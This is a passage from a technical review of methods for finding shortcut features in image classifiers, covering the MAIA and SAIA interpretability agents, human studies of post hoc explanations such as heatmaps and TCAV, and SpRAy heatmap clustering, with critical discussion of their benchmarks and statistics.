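The last two rows come closest to a comparison with slice discovery. A balanced set contains many dogs on unusual backgrounds, and slice discovery needs these exceptions too. MAIA did about as well without them as the penalty did with them, although the penalty did better when both used 22 neurons. This suggests that experiments on neurons can partly make up for missing exceptions. But nobody had to discover the groups in the balanced set, so the two rows don't measure how well slice discovery would have done.

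MAIA's task was also easier than an open audit, because the team had already chosen a network with a shortcut and asked MAIA to find neurons that ignored it. The result comes from one network and one dataset of generated pictures, and such a dataset may suit MAIA because it also uses generated pictures in its experiments.

The evidence on MAIA's descriptions is mixed. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 simulated neurons with known correct labels. When people judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth, they chose MAIA's over MILAN's 73% of the time, and over those of human experts with the same tools 53% of the time. In the later crowd study of real neurons, however, MAIA scored below linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA needs human supervision because its conclusions can be biased towards its first hypothesis or based on too few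 images.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) selects internal features without experiments. It describes each of 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP model with a list of five concepts. The language model GPT-5-mini then rates how strongly each list relates to background or location, on a scale from 1 to 5. The method switches off every direction rated 3 or more to make the model more robust on Waterbirds. A person spending five seconds per list would need almost six hours to do the same sorting. But the instructions to GPT-5-mini already name the suspected shortcut, so the method is a faster keyword search and does not discover unknown shortcuts.

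### The same agent working from outputs

MAIA can also experiment on a class score instead of a neuron's activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They gave MAIA the name of a class and asked it to find settings in which the classifier scored related images lower, or signs that it scored only part of the class highly. They describe the experiment as exploratory and say it revealed only broad kinds of failure.

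MAIA tested the classifier on pictures for the class "flagpole" and found that it behaved uniformly across them. Neuhaus and colleagues had looked inside a different network and found that it used American flags as a shortcut for the same class.

Both results could be right, even for a single network. MAIA looked for weak spots among pictures related to the class, whereas the flag shortcut produces a high score on pictures without a flagpole. The networks were different, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it shows how two searches of the same class can produce different results when they test different pictures.

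### SAIA and its simulated recognisers

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* extends the output-based approach with an agent called SAIA. It is similar to MAIA, and Rott Shaham worked on both. SAIA proposes attributes that a model might rely on, then generates and edits pictures to test them. The main addition is that SAIA must test its conclusion on new pictures before reporting it.

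In one example, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear recogniser gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote ten descriptions of teddy bear pictures that should score high if this was right, and ten that should score low. An image generator drew the pictures and the recogniser scored them. The highest-scoring pictures showed a child directly interacting with the bear, which gave SAIA a better hypothesis to test in the next round. SAIA stops when the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, or after ten rounds. Most runs take two to four rounds.

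The team tested SAIA on 130 simulated recognisers with known dependencies in 18 categories. Each recogniser combines two existing models. One detects an object, such as a bench, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach setting. If the object is missing, the recogniser returns a low random score. Otherwise the score depends on the attribute:

score with the attribute = detector's score

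score without the attribute = (1 − α) × detector's score

A bench that has a detector score of 0.8 but isn't on a beach gets 0.08 at α = 0.9 and 0.4 at α = 0.5.

The paper describes α inconsistently. It says that the program multiplies the score by α, but also that a higher α means stronger reliance. These statements can't both be right, because multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score. An appendix calls α = 1 "no discount" but reports that accuracy collapses once α rises above 0.5. The formula above fits most of the paper's description and its results, since even the correct descriptions predicted scores better at 0.9 than at 0.5.

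Sixty of the recognisers depend on the age or gender of a person in the picture. Half of these reverse a common association. For example, an apron recogniser responds more strongly when the person is a man. Only 33 depend on the setting, the shortcut many other benchmarks use. The rest depend on an object's colour, material or state, such as whether an umbrella is open.

### How much better was SAIA?

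The team compared SAIA with three alternatives. The simplest, in the style of MILAN, described the highest-scoring pictures and ran no experiments. The second was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no final test of its conclusion. The third ran ten such agents and kept the best description.

To test a description, the team generated ten pictures that should score high if the description was right and ten that should score low. The description's accuracy is the share of the 20 pictures whose results it predicted correctly. SAIA beat all three alternatives at both levels of reliance.

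This measure favours SAIA because it is almost the same as the test that determines whether SAIA continues. The comparison with ten agents is the fairest, since the team used the same score to choose the best of the agents' descriptions. SAIA still did better, which suggests that learning from a failed test helps more than making more attempts.

The team also showed GPT-4 the correct description of each recogniser and asked which of two candidates was closer to it. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to those of the three alternatives 59%, 60% and 62% of the time, plus or minus 2 or 3 points. Two equally good methods would each be preferred 50% of the time. SAIA would get 60% if its description were clearly better for one recogniser in five and GPT-4 guessed for the rest.

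SAIA's advantage is therefore modest on the measure it doesn't optimise. Its lead over the one-shot description was about the same as over the two agent-based alternatives. This suggests that running experiments without testing the conclusion was little better than describing the highest-scoring pictures, at least in GPT-4's judgment.

The comparison provides little evidence about neuron-label audits, although one of the alternatives uses MILAN's name. That alternative described pictures with high output scores, not the exemplars of hidden neurons. The benchmark is also unsuitable for such an audit. Each shortcut is a rule that the team added after training to connect two finished models, so no neuron learned it. An auditor might find a beach neuron in the attribute detector, but the detector can recognise many other things, and the auditor couldn't tell from its neurons which ones the rule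 uses.

Slice discovery would work on these recognisers if someone supplied labelled photographs. At α = 0.9, most of the benches with very low scores would be away from beaches, so a plain list of missed benches might be enough to reveal the shortcut. The team did not try this.

The benchmark also has no harmful spurious features. Its recognisers always give a low score when the object is missing, so they can't label an empty beach as a bench. SAIA's final test also uses only pictures that contain the object, so it would miss such features, as LANCE does.

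### When two attributes matter

The team built ten more recognisers that each depend on two attributes. Five need both attributes for a full score, and five need only one. Each count in the table is out of the five recognisers in that group.

| Agent and rule | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA, both required | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MAIA-style, both required | 0 | 4 | 1 |
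| SAIA, either sufficient | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MAIA-style, either sufficient | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper reports success rates of 80% and 20% for SAIA, which represent four successes out of five and one out of five. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 99%.

The second rule is harder to uncover because one attribute can hide the effect of the other. Suppose a recogniser gives a full score to any bench that is wooden or on a beach, and the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach. If the agent only changes the wood to metal or only moves the bench to a city, the score stays high because the other attribute is still present. The score drops only when the agent changes both. If the recogniser required both attributes, either change alone would lower the score.

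For this bench recogniser, SAIA concluded that the model responded more strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five cases, so the team's suggestion that it stops after finding one can't fully explain its poor results under this rule.

An auditor should expect the same difficulty with real classifiers, such as the ox classifier, which has several background cues. Editing combinations of attributes would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes.

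### Surprising shortcuts and unreliable pictures

SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for the recognisers that reversed a common association. The team thinks the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because people are least likely to find unexpected shortcuts on their own.

The image generator has similar biases. Given the prompt "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If a tie recogniser relies on the presence of a man, these pictures all score high, leaving no low-scoring pictures to compare them with.

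The team tested this on only one recogniser, by replacing "a person" with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of SAIA's picture requests and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence on men every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. In another test, the team blanked out half of the picture requests, so the generator drew unrelated things. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials.

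### Findings on real models

The team also used SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector for driving. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and is biased toward bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

The team then checked five such findings on real photographs. The table gives the models' average scores on pictures with and without the reported attribute.

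| Model and concept | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences are in the expected direction on real photographs. But the differences for CLIP are smaller than on generated pictures, and the one for wine glasses is almost zero.

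For YOLOv8, the differences are much larger on real photographs than on generated pictures. For pedestrians, the difference is 0.42 on real photographs and 0.21 on generated pictures. The larger figure may exaggerate the effect of the crosswalk, because pedestrians away from a crosswalk may also be farther from the camera or partly hidden, and the team doesn't mention matching the photographs for distance or visibility. The smaller figure may be closer to the true effect, although generated pictures can also change in unintended ways.

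A full SAIA run of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At two to four rounds per class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost less than $3,000 and take between two weeks and two months on one graphics card. People would still have to decide which reported attributes are harmful, which the team deliberately leaves to them.

### Do explanations help people reject a flawed model?

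The tests of MAIA and SAIA don't show whether people would make better decisions with such descriptions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three other kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. The third kind lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

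The team worked with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. To check that a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model moves to the planted class

A model counted as flawed if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The test changes only the signal, so it directly measures the model's reliance on that signal.

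In the main study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend them for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
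|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to clearly reject the flawed model, but the explanations did lower its median rating from 4 to 3. The team reports these results as statistically significant. People given heatmaps or TCAV also gave the flawed model a lower median rating than the sound one. They seem to have lost some confidence in the flawed model without concluding that it was unfit for use.

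Among the groups that were warned, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed model. The warning alone was not enough, since people who were warned but saw no explanation still gave it a median rating of 4.

TCAV can test only the concepts a user supplies. In a separate test on hand X-rays, the team compared sound and flawed models using medical concepts alone, and TCAV did not reveal that one of them relied on the hospital tag. It also failed to detect reliance on blur, even when the team tested for blur directly.

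A neuron label might help here by suggesting "text" or "tag" to someone who hadn't thought of it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this or the use of slices. Johnson and colleagues' slice readers also had no hint, but they only had to describe a group with many mistakes, so their success rate isn't comparable with these ratings.

The heatmaps also produced false alarms. On pictures with a hospital tag, they often highlighted the tag even for sound models, which didn't rely on it. The team compared these heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a measure where two random images score close to zero. This is a reason for caution about the ImageNet searches, in which people judged features partly from heatmaps, although those heatmaps showed single neurons or components, not whole predictions.

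### Clustering explanations instead of mistakes

SpRAy clusters heatmaps, so it falls somewhere between an audit of the network's internals and slice discovery. Delzer and Bender (2026) used it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* to identify which pictures contained a misleading cue.

To make a heatmap, a program starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer:

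neuron's share = (its contribution ÷ all contributions) × amount being passed back

If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to an output and the program has 8 to pass back, it gives them 6 and 2. When the program reaches the first layer, each pixel has a share of the class score. SpRAy then groups pictures with similar heatmaps, and a person looks at the pictures to work out what the network relied on in each group.

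SpRAy doesn't need misclassified images. In one example, half the training pictures of the digit 0 were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

Delzer and Bender mainly compared ways to correct shortcuts. Several of these methods need labels showing which pictures contain the cue, so the researchers ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They deliberately made the task hard by using little data and a very strong correlation between cue and class. The validation pictures also contained the correlation, as they often would in practice.

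SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. The smallest groups contain the exceptions, such as pictures that show the cue with the wrong class. Slice discovery depends on the same exceptions, so it would probably struggle with this data too.

Delzer and Bender say they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling the pictures by hand. Domino and GH-ESD also sort pictures into groups, so they are natural alternatives to try. Running them on the same networks would at least show whether clustering the networks' mistakes works better than clustering explanations when exceptions are scarce.
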